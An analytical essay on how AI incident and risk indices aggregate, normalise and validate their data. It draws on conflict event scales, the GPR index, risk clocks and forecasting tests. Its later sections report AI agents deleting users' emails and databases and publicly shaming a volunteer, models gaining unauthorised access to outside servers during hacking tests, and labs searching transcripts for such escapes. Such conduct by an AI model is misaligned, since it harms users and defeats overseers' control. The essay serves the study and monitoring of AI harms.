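After coders score each event's direction and severity, a monitor needs a rule for combining hundreds of scores into one monthly number. The same scores can make a month look better than the previous one under one reasonable rule and worse under another.

### The Goldstein scale

WEIS, an early dataset of diplomatic events, sorted events into types such as threats and visits, but researchers who used it wanted a continuous measure of how well two countries were getting on. *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (Goldstein, 1992) gave each type a weight based on the judgements of a small panel of international relations scholars. The weights in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* run from −10.0 for a military attack to 8.3 for military aid. Breaking off diplomatic relations has a weight of −7.0, a formal complaint −2.4, a meeting 1.0 and a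 substantive agreement 6.5.

Analysts often add up the weights of a month's events, so the total is positive if cooperation outweighs conflict. But opposite events can cancel out. If a military attack (−10.0) leads to a truce (+2.9), a meeting (+1.0) and a substantive agreement (+6.5) in the same month, the total is +0.4, about the same as in a month when almost nothing happened. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, point out that fighting and talking often coincide in conflicts such as the Israeli-Palestinian one, because outsiders respond to violence by pressing for talks. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) lists American military aid to Ukraine (−8.0) and a prisoner exchange (+7.0) among the main US–Russian events of 2022. Publishing separate totals for conflict and cooperation avoids this cancellation.

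Averaging has a different fault. Because a mean depends on the mix of events, additional friendly statements can lower it and make relations look worse. In the same dataset, which covers 373,020 events worldwide, the mean score fell from 4.09 in the 2000s to 3.88 in the 2010s. Conflict made up about 14% of events in both decades. The mean fell because verbal cooperation, which has lower weights than material cooperation, became a larger share of the total.

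The length of the period matters too. *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization* (2025) warns that if a political shock disrupts trade for only a month or two, quarterly or yearly averages can make cause and effect appear simultaneous. An annual AI index would similarly do little to show whether incidents rose before or after a particular model came out.

Goldstein's weights also depend only on the type of event. *An Ordinal Latent Variable Model of Conflict Intensity* (Stoehr, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) compared the version for CAMEO, a later list of event types, with casualties in a dataset of 112,089 events. "Fight" and "mass violence" both have a weight of −10.0, but "fight" events caused 9 casualties on average and "mass violence" events caused 42. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) uses a language model to adjust the standard weights for severity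 and historical context. This uses more of the available information, but the analyst has to check the model's adjustments as well as the weights.

Schrodt (2007) says in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale* that the CAMEO weights were made "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". Another project had tried a web survey of experts instead, but the experts' estimates never converged.

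### Twenty small incidents or one large one

Suppose an AI monitor scores incidents for severity from 1 to 10. Month A has twenty incidents of severity 1. Month B has one of severity 10 and two of severity 1.

| Rule | Month A | Month B | Worse month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 20 | 3 | A |
| Sum of severities | 20 | 12 | A |
| Mean severity | 1 | 4 | B |
| Maximum severity | 1 | 10 | B |
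| Sum of squared severities | 20 | 102 | B |

Adding up the scores can make ten trivial incidents count as much as one disaster. Schrodt and Gerner recall a standing joke that "3 riots equals a nuclear war" on the scale for COPDAB, another early dataset. Inciting a riot scored 44 on that scale, and full-scale war scored 102.

The mean can fall when harm increases. If Month B had eight more incidents of severity 1, its mean would drop from 4 to 1.8. The maximum ignores every incident except the most severe, so Month B would score 10 whether it had no other incidents or a thousand.

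Squaring the scores is one way to make severe incidents count for much more, but a smaller power is enough to change the result here. If the monitor raises each severity to a power before adding, Month B becomes the worse month at any power above about 1.26.

### Why the gaps between categories matter

Severity scores usually only rank incidents, so the monitor can't calculate the right power from them. A codebook may establish that a 3 is worse than a 2 without establishing that the gap between them is the same as the gap between a 2 and a 1. Suppose one month has two incidents at level 2, and another has one at level 1 and one at level 3. The months tie with weights of 1, 2 and 3, the second is worse with weights of 1, 2 and 10, and the first is worse with weights of 1, 5 and 6. All three sets of weights keep the categories in the same order.

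Some comparisons don't depend on the gaps. Let *N*ₖ be the number of incidents at level *k* or above, and *w*ₖ the weight of level *k*. The weighted sum equals

*w*₁*N*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*N*₂ + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*N*₃ + …

If the weights are positive and increase with severity, every multiplier in this formula is positive. So if one month has more incidents than another at or above each severity level, it has a higher sum under any such weights. Neither month A nor month B meets this condition, because A has more incidents overall but B has more at level 10.

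Quantities such as deaths or money lost can show how far apart two events are in severity, which categories cannot. Stoehr and colleagues used casualties, Goldstein weights and the types of actor involved to sort events into hidden classes of intensity. They required events in higher classes to typically have more casualties and involve greater hostility, and found that five classes fitted the data best. An AI monitor could do something similar with financial losses or injuries, though many AI incidents have no figure for either.

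### Adding and multiplying components

The same choices arise when an index combines components instead of events. Suppose one AI company gets an A (4 points) for publishing safety documents and an F (0) for protecting its models from theft, while another gets a C (2) for both. Both companies average 2, because averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* averages scores from six domains this way.

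A multiplicative rule such as the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the first company 0 and the second 2. This makes sense if one failure can defeat the whole system, since good documents won't help once someone has stolen the model. V-Dem averages an additive and a multiplicative version of its Electoral Democracy Index.

Whether to add or multiply components depends on how they produce harm. The harms from fraud and injury add up, whereas harm from a coding agent is the number of harmful attempts multiplied by the share that get past the safeguards. Multiplication makes small errors matter more. If a company reports that its safeguards block 99% of attempts but they block only 98%, the share getting through is 2% instead of 1%, and the harm is twice what the company's figure implies. Multiplication also fails with signed scales like Goldstein's,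 because multiplying the negative scores of two hostile acts gives a positive number.

### Testing the weights

The simplest test of an index is to recalculate it with other defensible weights. Suppose a monitor records these incidents:

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Second year | 100 | 24 | 8 |

The index rises by 15%, from 150 to 172, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but falls by 9%, from 460 to 420, with weights of 1, 5 and 25. If each severity level counts a fixed number of times as much as the one below, the index rises when that number is below about 3.2 and falls when it is above. A monitor could publish this threshold so that readers who think a severe incident is at least ten times as bad as a moderate one would know that the index should have fallen. It should also recalculate the index without its largest event to check whether a single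 score accounts for the trend.

Schrodt and Gerner tested weights on Middle Eastern events from 1979 to 1995 by checking how well each scheme assigned months to political phases they had defined in advance. Goldstein's weights classified 85.6% of months correctly. Counting every event as 1 did better, at 94.4%, and recording only whether any event had been reported that month achieved 89.2%. Data in random order scored about 60%.

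Schrodt and Gerner also had a program search for the weights that best divided the period into phases. Across 100 runs, it found similar dates for the divisions, but the sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (0.08 on average). They concluded that most of the useful information was in the number of events.

Weights may still matter for an AI index. Their method used dozens of series at once, one for each pair of actors, to tell phases apart, whereas a monitor publishes a single total, and the weights may determine whether that total rises or falls. They also acknowledge that if the number of reports carries most of the information, differences in press coverage will affect the results. A better severity scale won't correct for those differences.

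### The Geopolitical Risk index

The Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index deals with part of this coverage problem by dividing by the total number of articles. The economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built the original index from the share of newspaper articles containing certain word combinations, such as "war" within two words of "threat". They excluded articles with words such as "movie" or "anniversary".

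Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, replaced the word search with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They started with 8.5 million articles that three American newspapers had published between 1960 and 2025. A broad keyword filter kept 4.6 million, and the model read the headline and first 2,000 characters of each. It gave every article a score from 0 to 1, and 1.2 million scored above zero. The index for each day is

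*c* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *A*,

where the *s* values are the articles' scores, *A* is the total number of articles in the three newspapers that day, and *c* is a constant that makes the average 100 for 1985–2019.

The scores have the same problem as other ordered categories. Five articles about minor tensions, at 0.2 each, add as much to the index as one article about imminent war at 1.0. The instructions also include 0.2 in both the "no mention" of risk band and the minor tensions band, so an article that doesn't mention risk can still add to the index.

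Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for the size of the newspapers. If they publish twice as many articles on every subject, the total score and the number of articles both double, so the index stays the same. But the index rises if they cut local news. If the day's scores add up to 30 and the newspapers publish 300 articles, the ratio is 0.10. If they drop 100 local stories, the ratio becomes 0.15, a 50% increase even though neither the world nor the reporting about war has changed. The division also doesn't correct for editors becoming more interested in war. Iacoviello and Tong's data page, *AI-GPR Index* (2026), accordingly describes the index as risk "as perceived in the news".

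Anyone using this method to monitor AI would have to choose between all news and AI news as the denominator. Suppose articles about AI incidents double from 100 to 200, all articles about AI quadruple from 1,000 to 4,000, and total news stays at 100,000 articles. Incident articles double as a share of all news, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but halve as a share of AI news, from 10% to 5%. Neither share adjusts for how much people use AI.

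### How well the GPR index was tested

Iacoviello and Tong compared the model's scores with human scores for 1,050 articles and found a correlation of 0.81. Human and model scores agreed on whether an article contained any risk 91.6% of the time (Cohen's kappa of about 0.80). The human reader rejected 13% of the 315 articles that the model flagged, compared with 21% for the keyword method.

The correlation between human and model scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 in every decade. This doesn't establish that the model's bias is stable over time, though Iacoviello and Tong treat the stable correlation as evidence that the bias doesn't vary systematically. If the model scored every article from the 2020s 30% too high, the correlation for that decade would be unchanged, but the index would still rise. Comparing the average human and model scores in each decade would be a better test. Over the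 whole sample, the model's average was 0.132 and the human average was 0.101.

As a check on the keyword filter, the model scored 2,000 articles that the filter had excluded, and only 0.9% got a positive score. This is reassuring about the filter, but the check would not catch articles that the model itself misjudges.

Repeating the scoring with the same model gave identical results for 98% of articles. Other OpenAI models' scores correlated with the original ones at 0.86 to 0.90, but their average scores differed; GPT-5-mini's was 0.17. Iacoviello and Tong say such differences disappear when they rescale the index, which is true if one model scores the entire archive. If they switched to GPT-5-mini partway through, the index could jump by about 30%.

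They also tested whether the index relates to stock returns as economic theory predicts. Stock returns were 0.13 percentage points lower in weeks when the new index rose by one standard deviation, compared with 0.09 for the keyword version. The stronger link suggests that the new index contains less noise, but it is weaker evidence that the index measures the actual danger of war, since investors read the same newspapers.

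Outsiders can check all this using the published search terms, instructions and formula. Iacoviello and Tong put the cost of scoring the whole archive at about $450, but anyone repeating the work would also need access to the articles and the same model.

### What the clocks disclose

The two best-known risk clocks are much harder to check. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, setting it at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board reviews the clock every year and publishes its reasons, but no formula. According to ITWeb, the 2026 setting is 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than before and the closest ever, because of nuclear tensions, climate change, failing international cooperation and the rapid development of AI. An outsider can't tell how many of the four seconds are due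 to AI, or whether progress on climate would have cancelled them.

IMD's AI Safety Clock has more specific inputs. IMD says it tracks over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a proprietary dashboard, and combines this data with expert judgement. It assesses regulation and AI's sophistication, autonomy and "execution", meaning the ability to act on the physical world. IMD's description of its method doesn't include the weights, the experts' individual ratings or a rule for converting assessments into minutes.

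The first four readings below come from IMD (2025) and the last from its March 2026 announcement. IMD's clock page still shows 18 minutes.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Average movement per month since last reading |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 minute |
| February 2025 | 24 | 1.0 minute |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 minutes |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 minutes |

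IMD called the September 2025 move the largest yet and wrote of "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". But that move followed the longest gap between readings, and the clock's monthly pace had slowed. IMD may intend each minute to represent more danger as midnight approaches, but its method page doesn't explain this.

An outsider can't reproduce the moves from IMD's reasons either. IMD cited more capable models, wider use of AI agents, military AI and American deregulation for both September 2025 and March 2026, but it moved the clock by four minutes the first time and two the second. In both announcements, it also said that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", so it may have counted the same development twice. In March, IMD also described job cuts at Amazon and the start of enforcement of the EU's AI law, but didn't say whether either had affected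 the reading.

Clocks are usually defended as a way to communicate. IMD says its clock is meant to signal trends and raise awareness among the public and policymakers, not to make a prediction. This defence of the format is fair, because a clock can express a group's judgement in a form that people remember. But IMD also calls its approach "more rigorous" than the speculative opinions behind most predictions about advanced AI, and readers can't check that claim without the ratings and the conversion rule.

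IMD could keep the clock and publish those alongside it. If it also reported on fixed dates, even when the reading hadn't changed, readers could compare how fast the clock moved in each period.

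## Separating rising danger from rising use and reporting

A monitor can publish every weight and formula and still leave readers unsure why its count rose. The number of events it records depends on three factors:

*R* = *E* × *h* × *p*.

*E* is exposure, such as the number of tasks people give to AI agents. *h* is the harm rate, the average number of harmful events per unit of exposure. *p* is the reporting probability.

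Suppose a monitor records 100 incidents in one year and 300 in the next. At least four histories fit.

| | Tasks | Harmful events per 1,000 tasks | Share recorded | Harmful events | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 3 million | 1 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Second year, worse agents | 1 million | 3 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
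| Second year, more reporting | 1 million | 1 | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Second year, all three changed | 4 million | 0.5 | 15% | 2,000 | 300 |

In the last history, agents cause half as much harm per task as before, but total harm has doubled and the count has tripled. An analyst who knows how much two of the factors grew can find the third by division, but for most AI harms, analysts don't know how much any of them grew.

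The harm rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If harmful events quadruple while the number of users doubles and each user assigns five times as many tasks, harm per user doubles but harm per task falls by 60%. A regulator worried about the public might prefer to track harm per user, while a company deciding whether to give an agent another job might prefer harm per task.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts

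The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues designed it to find incidents too technical or minor for the news, using screenshots and shared chat links that people post on X. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or chat link. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts.

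A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, passed 183,420 of the posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for "scheming" and related behaviour. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. A score of 4 means an innocent explanation is still plausible, while a 5 means scheming or related behaviour is the more plausible explanation. The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a well-documented minor act can score as high as a poorly documented serious one.

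Of the screened posts, 895 scored at least 5. Many described the same event, so software merged posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product and type of action within 60 days. One group contained 112 posts about a single agent that had deleted a user's emails. Without merging, that event would have made up an eighth of the count. After a review of the larger groups, 698 unique incidents remained.

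The review probably missed a few duplicates. It counted five posts about the coding company Replit as five incidents, although the paper describes one as a later report of a database deletion, one as a follow-up about a wiped codebase and one as a round-up of several agents' actions. The database deletion also looks like Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, before the study period began. These errors hardly affect the total, but they show that the chart dates some incidents by when people discussed them rather than when they happened.

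To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, agreeing with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70. The researchers averaged the two ratings, discussing any that differed by more than two points, and compared this consensus with ratings from nine language models. Opus 4.6 agreed with it most closely, at 0.77. An average of two ratings contains less random error than either rating alone and is therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't mean Opus 4.6 is more reliable than a person. The researchers also picked the best model using the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its score.

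A test of 52 posts can't show whether Opus accepts a small share of the posts it should reject. Even a small share would matter, because only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Opus wrongly accepted one screened post in 1,000, it would produce about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. But a constant error rate would not explain the rise in incidents. False reports would grow only as fast as the number of screened posts, so removing them would make the remaining increase steeper.

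### Sensitivity to the cut-off

There were 516 incidents that scored 5, 152 that scored 6, 29 that scored 7 and one that scored 8. A cut-off of 7 would leave only 30 incidents. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

Some of the clustering at 5 may come from the grader. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which describes another project that uses language models to rate incidents, warns that their ratings can cluster. Opus also had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure between two. This turns doubtful 6s into 5s and removes doubtful 5s from the dataset.

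Many posts may also fall just below the cut-off. The dataset has more than three times as many 5s as 6s. If there were three times as many 4s as 5s, about 1,500 posts would have narrowly missed the cut-off, and a grader that scored a tenth of them one point higher would raise the count by over a fifth.

The growth rate is less sensitive to the cut-off. A stricter cut-off would alter it only if the mix of scores changed during the five months. The scoring standard stayed the same throughout, because Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also scored the posts from October. The researchers told the model that scores of 7 to 9 should be "a reliable indicator of trends", but 30 incidents are too few for a monthly trend, so the published trend rests mainly on the weakest evidence that qualifies.

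### Explanations for the fivefold rise

The 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents, from 65 to 319, is far too large to be chance. Screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. If the reporting probability grew as fast as the screened posts, agent use and the harm rate together must account for the remaining 2.9-fold increase. In that case, the harm rate was unchanged if people used agents 2.9 times as much by March, and had about halved if they used them six times as much. The study has no usage data to distinguish these cases.

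A large increase in use is plausible because companies released new products during the study, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, also appeared. Such products can raise the average harm rate even if none of them gets worse. Suppose ordinary chatbots cause one incident per 10,000 tasks and agents cause one per 1,000. If agents' share of a million tasks rises from 10% to 50%, incidents rise from 190 to 550, which is also a 2.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents could explain their result.

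Their two comparisons adjust for people posting more about AI, but not for people posting better evidence. Coding agents produce text logs that are easy to screenshot, so a complaint about one may be more likely to reach a score of 5 than a similar complaint about a chatbot. A famous case can also prompt other users to share their own experiences, and merging duplicates doesn't remove those. Dividing by screened posts may also correct too much, because real incidents themselves generate screened posts.

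It is also unclear how many of these incidents involve scheming. An incident can qualify through misalignment or covertness alone, so one action that a user didn't want may be enough. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but a screenshot seldom shows everything the user had asked for. Some incidents also rely on the AI's confession after the user confronted it. This is weak evidence of a motive because language models often accept whatever explanation an angry user suggests. The researchers write that misunderstood instructions may better explain the more severe harms, such as deleted databases.

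Users probably experienced more incidents of this kind in March than in October. But the study doesn't show that AI systems had become more prone to misbehavior, and the researchers say their method can't reliably track such a change.

### The Observatory's later figures

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's count, bringing the total for 2026 to over 1,600. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called July a record, which may well be true for a calendar month, but the original study had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless "more than 300" means well over 300, the daily rate in July was about the same as four months earlier, and the doubling from June mostly reversed an earlier fall.

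These comparisons are valid only if the method stayed the same. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory still relies on posts on X, most of this year's cases come from software developers, and the definition of an incident matches the one in the study. The article doesn't mention whether the search terms, scoring model or cut-off have changed. Some changes would be hard to avoid, because the search terms include the names of AI models. The software that merges duplicates also uses a list of products, and in the study its GPT entries stopped at GPT-5. The Observatory will miss posts and merge fewer duplicates if it doesn't update these lists, but each update may shift the count.

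The Observatory also told reporters that a growing share of incidents were more severe. Greater use alone wouldn't explain this, since it should raise minor and severe incidents by the same proportion. Agents may be behaving worse, or people may be trusting them with more important work. If the severity rating still depends partly on how strong the evidence is, better screenshots could also explain the increase.

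AIM logged the Observatory's July count as an event. An earlier AIM entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), also describes a general pattern. A rise in AIM's count is therefore not fully independent confirmation of a rise in the Observatory's.

### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Isaak Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to avoid these problems in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. They estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods and compare how fast each grew, instead of trying to interpret a count.

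The method starts with a question: how many harmful events occur per period among certain people or systems with a given opportunity for harm? It uses figures from an authoritative source, such as a crash register, if one exists. Otherwise, it combines partial sources or uses expert estimates. It gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases supply only a minimum for harm, so changes in press coverage usually have little effect on the result. The two trends then determine a label.

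| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too flat or uncertain, the label is Unclassifiable. The label "Mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still rises if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls.

Their main example is the self-harm question for which they also searched AIID. Exposure here means conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm. The researchers estimated that weekly US users of chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They also used OpenAI's published ratings of its models' replies in difficult conversations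 of this kind to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm: conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

By this estimate, harm rose by two thirds while the average conversation became much safer. Individual cases in AIID tripled over the same period. Taken literally, that would mean the reporting probability rose 1.8-fold, since 3 × 0.56 × 1.8 is about 3. But there were only eight such cases, and they were far more extreme than a typical bad reply.

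To express their uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then ran a simulation, which gave these weights:

- Mitigating: 58.6%
- Unclassifiable: 31.6%
- Escalating: 9.8%

The weights are not ordinary probabilities, because the researchers' formula moves weight to Unclassifiable when the simulation runs disagree about direction. Harm per exposure clearly fell in about 82% of runs and clearly rose in about 14%. The weights also depend heavily on the assumed errors, which the paper calls rough estimates. If the harm estimate could be off by a factor of 3 instead of 2, Mitigating would drop to about 39% and Unclassifiable would have the largest weight, at about 49%.

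### Testing the self-harm estimate

The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but here the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable replies. If they overestimated the 0.15% by half in both years, harm and exposure would both be too high by half, and harm per exposure would be unchanged. The fall to 0.56 therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

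OpenAI used challenging conversations, so 60% probably overstates how often ordinary conversations went wrong. This would not affect the trend if the overstatement was the same in both years. The 2024 figure is less certain because the researchers applied 60% to the whole year, but OpenAI published no ratings for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Still, harm per exposure rose only if the true share in 2024 was below 33%.

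The researchers also assumed that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025, and the share of undesirable replies from its competitors stayed at 60% all year. The overall share would then be 43% instead of 33%, still well below 60%. This average could hide serious problems on platforms popular with teenagers, such as Character.AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing those platforms separately.

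Comparing whole years hides what happened within 2025. The researchers' inputs imply slightly fewer harmful conversations in December 2025 than in January 2024, because there were seven times as many users but each got about an eighth as many bad replies on average. Most of the harm in 2025 came before August, while use was growing fast and replies had not yet improved. Someone who saw only the yearly totals might conclude that harm was still rising at the end of 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

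The method works better when reporting the harm is mandatory. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The method gave the label "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The mileage for 2025 is extrapolated from data on the robotaxi company Waymo, whose share of all automated driving could be 49% or 68% depending on the source. The estimate uses the average of the two. The rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with a 49% share and about 7.5 with a 68% share, so the rate falls in both cases.

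Deliberate attacks are harder to assess, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, the researchers found no usable measure of exposure, and the data on harm conflicted. In one company's annual reports, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers labelled the trend Unclassifiable. The Observatory's series would probably get the same label, since nobody has estimated how much people used the agents it tracks.

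### When laboratories search their own records

AI companies have transcripts of what their models did, so they can find incidents that no user or journalist noticed. In the summer of 2026, several of them disclosed serious cases in quick succession. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes the sequence. In July, an OpenAI system broke into another company's server during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar case. An OpenAI employee later said the company had had earlier incidents too. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, covered the first two companies' disclosures together.

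A chart of disclosures would show a sudden rise in dangerous behaviour that summer, at least partly because companies were looking for incidents that had already happened. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model might have had internet access, and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while preparing transcripts for outside investigators, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026.

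Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The number of known incidents went from zero to three to four because incidents became more likely to be reported. Dating the fourth incident by its disclosure would place it at least seven months too late.

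The choice of denominator also matters. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower because the larger set included many transcripts in which this kind of incident was unlikely or impossible, not because Anthropic's models had become safer between the two searches. The smaller set is the better denominator for the risk of a break-in during a hacking test, though it leaves out the transcripts that the first search missed.

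The wider search covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts without finding another comparable case, which suggests that few such cases remain in those records. The Observatory can't draw a similar conclusion, because it has no access to conversations that users didn't post. But Anthropic's result applies only to incidents its scan could recognise. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed misbehaviour that took place entirely on an isolated machine.

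A laboratory could estimate the share of incidents its search misses by planting known examples among its transcripts. If the search found 40 of 50 planted incidents, its detection rate would be about 80%. If it also found four real incidents, the estimated true total would be about five. The planted examples would have to resemble the real ones, including those that are hard to spot. A laboratory that repeated the same search every quarter, and published the detection rate and the number of relevant tasks, would give outsiders an estimate of all three factors.

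## Testing whether an indicator gives warning

Even a series corrected for use and reporting describes only harm that has already happened. A dataset could correctly record every death in a war without helping to predict where the next war will start. An indicator gives warning only if bad outcomes follow its high readings more often than its low ones.

### Scoring predictions of rare events

In an out-of-sample test, researchers build a model on one set of data and judge it on data they haven't used. For a forecasting model, the second set should come from a later period, and the model should use only information that analysts had at the time of each forecast. The test is needed because a model with enough variables can fit past data by chance and still forecast poorly.

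When crises are rare, the share of correct predictions is a poor test of an indicator, because someone who never predicts a crisis will nearly always be right. Precision (the share of alarms followed by a crisis) and recall (the share of crises preceded by an alarm) are more useful.

The Brier score is for forecasts expressed as probabilities. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

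*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the forecast probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

When events are rare, almost any forecaster who gives low probabilities will score well. Suppose wars begin in 20 of 1,000 country-months (one country in one month). A forecaster who gives every country-month a 2% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0196, where lower is better. A better forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 150 country-months, which include 15 of the 20 onsets, and a 0.6% chance to each of the rest. This forecaster has narrowed three quarters of the onsets down to 15% of the country-months, but the score is 0.0185, only about 6% better.

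A Brier score therefore means little until an analyst compares it with the score of a simple baseline. One baseline gives every case the historical average. Another predicts no change from this month to the next, which is hard to beat in conflict forecasting. Suppose 10 of 100 countries are at war. Next month nine of those wars continue, one ends, and one new war begins. The "no change" baseline would be right about 98 countries, with precision and recall of 90%, but it can never predict a new war. A model can also get a high overall score while missing every new war, so researchers have to score onsets separately.

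### The Political Instability Task Force

Governments long relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk of instability. According to USIP, a US peace institute, the experts' failure to predict major events led to efforts to build statistical models. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force produced one of the best-known models. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues describe a version that predicts the onset of instability two years ahead. They counted civil wars, genocides, collapses of central authority and sharp moves away from democracy as instability, and found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in only 1.9% of country-years.

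The researchers compared 117 cases in which a country was about to become unstable with 351 cases from the same regions and years in which the country stayed stable. After trying many variables, they kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. In partial democracies with polarised, winner-take-all politics, the odds of instability were over 30 times those in full autocracies.

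The model correctly classified about 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases. But the sample contained one unstable case for every three stable ones, so about 59% of the model's alarms were correct. Onsets are far rarer in the real world, so most alarms there would be false. Goldstone and colleagues tested the model under real-world conditions by ranking all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004 and treating the top fifth as alarms.

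| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| In the top fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the top fifth | 3 | 992 |

Of the 21 onsets, 18 occurred in countries on the list, a recall of 86%. A random fifth of countries would have included about four. Precision was only 7%. The model was right in 81% of country-years, whereas predicting stability everywhere would have been right in 98% but would have missed all 21 onsets.

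Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on what the user would do in response to an alarm. The list had about 25 countries a year, of which roughly two became unstable. A foreign ministry could reasonably study 25 countries more closely, but that would be far too many embassies to evacuate.

The test was only partly out of sample. For each forecast, the researchers estimated the weights from earlier data only, but they had chosen the variables using data up to 2003, so an analyst in 1994 would not have known which four to use. Four onsets that were added to the data later provide a cleaner but very small test, and three of them were in the top fifth.

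Another objection, from James Vreeland, was that the model might have been using violence to predict violence, because the coding of polarised politics took some low-level violence into account. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest and found that the effect of regime type hardly changed. AI monitors need a similar check, because a risk score that includes news of AI incidents may "predict" further news of the same incidents.

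### Why onsets are harder to predict

The Task Force's model was better at identifying where instability might occur than when. Its accuracy fell only to 75% when it used data from four years before instability began, so it can't have relied much on events in the final months. Slow-moving structural variables, such as infant mortality, keep many of the same countries on the list year after year. Almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth became unstable within five years.

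ViEWS, the Scandinavian forecasting system, adds monthly event data to improve the timing. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that forecast conflict in Africa for each of the next 36 months. At country level, it estimated the probability of at least 25 battle-related deaths in a month. To evaluate the system, the researchers trained its models on data from 1990 to 2012, adjusted and weighted them using data from 2013 to 2015, and tested them on 2016 to 2018. They trained each model separately for each forecast distance, because information that helps predict conflict one month ahead may be useless three years ahead.

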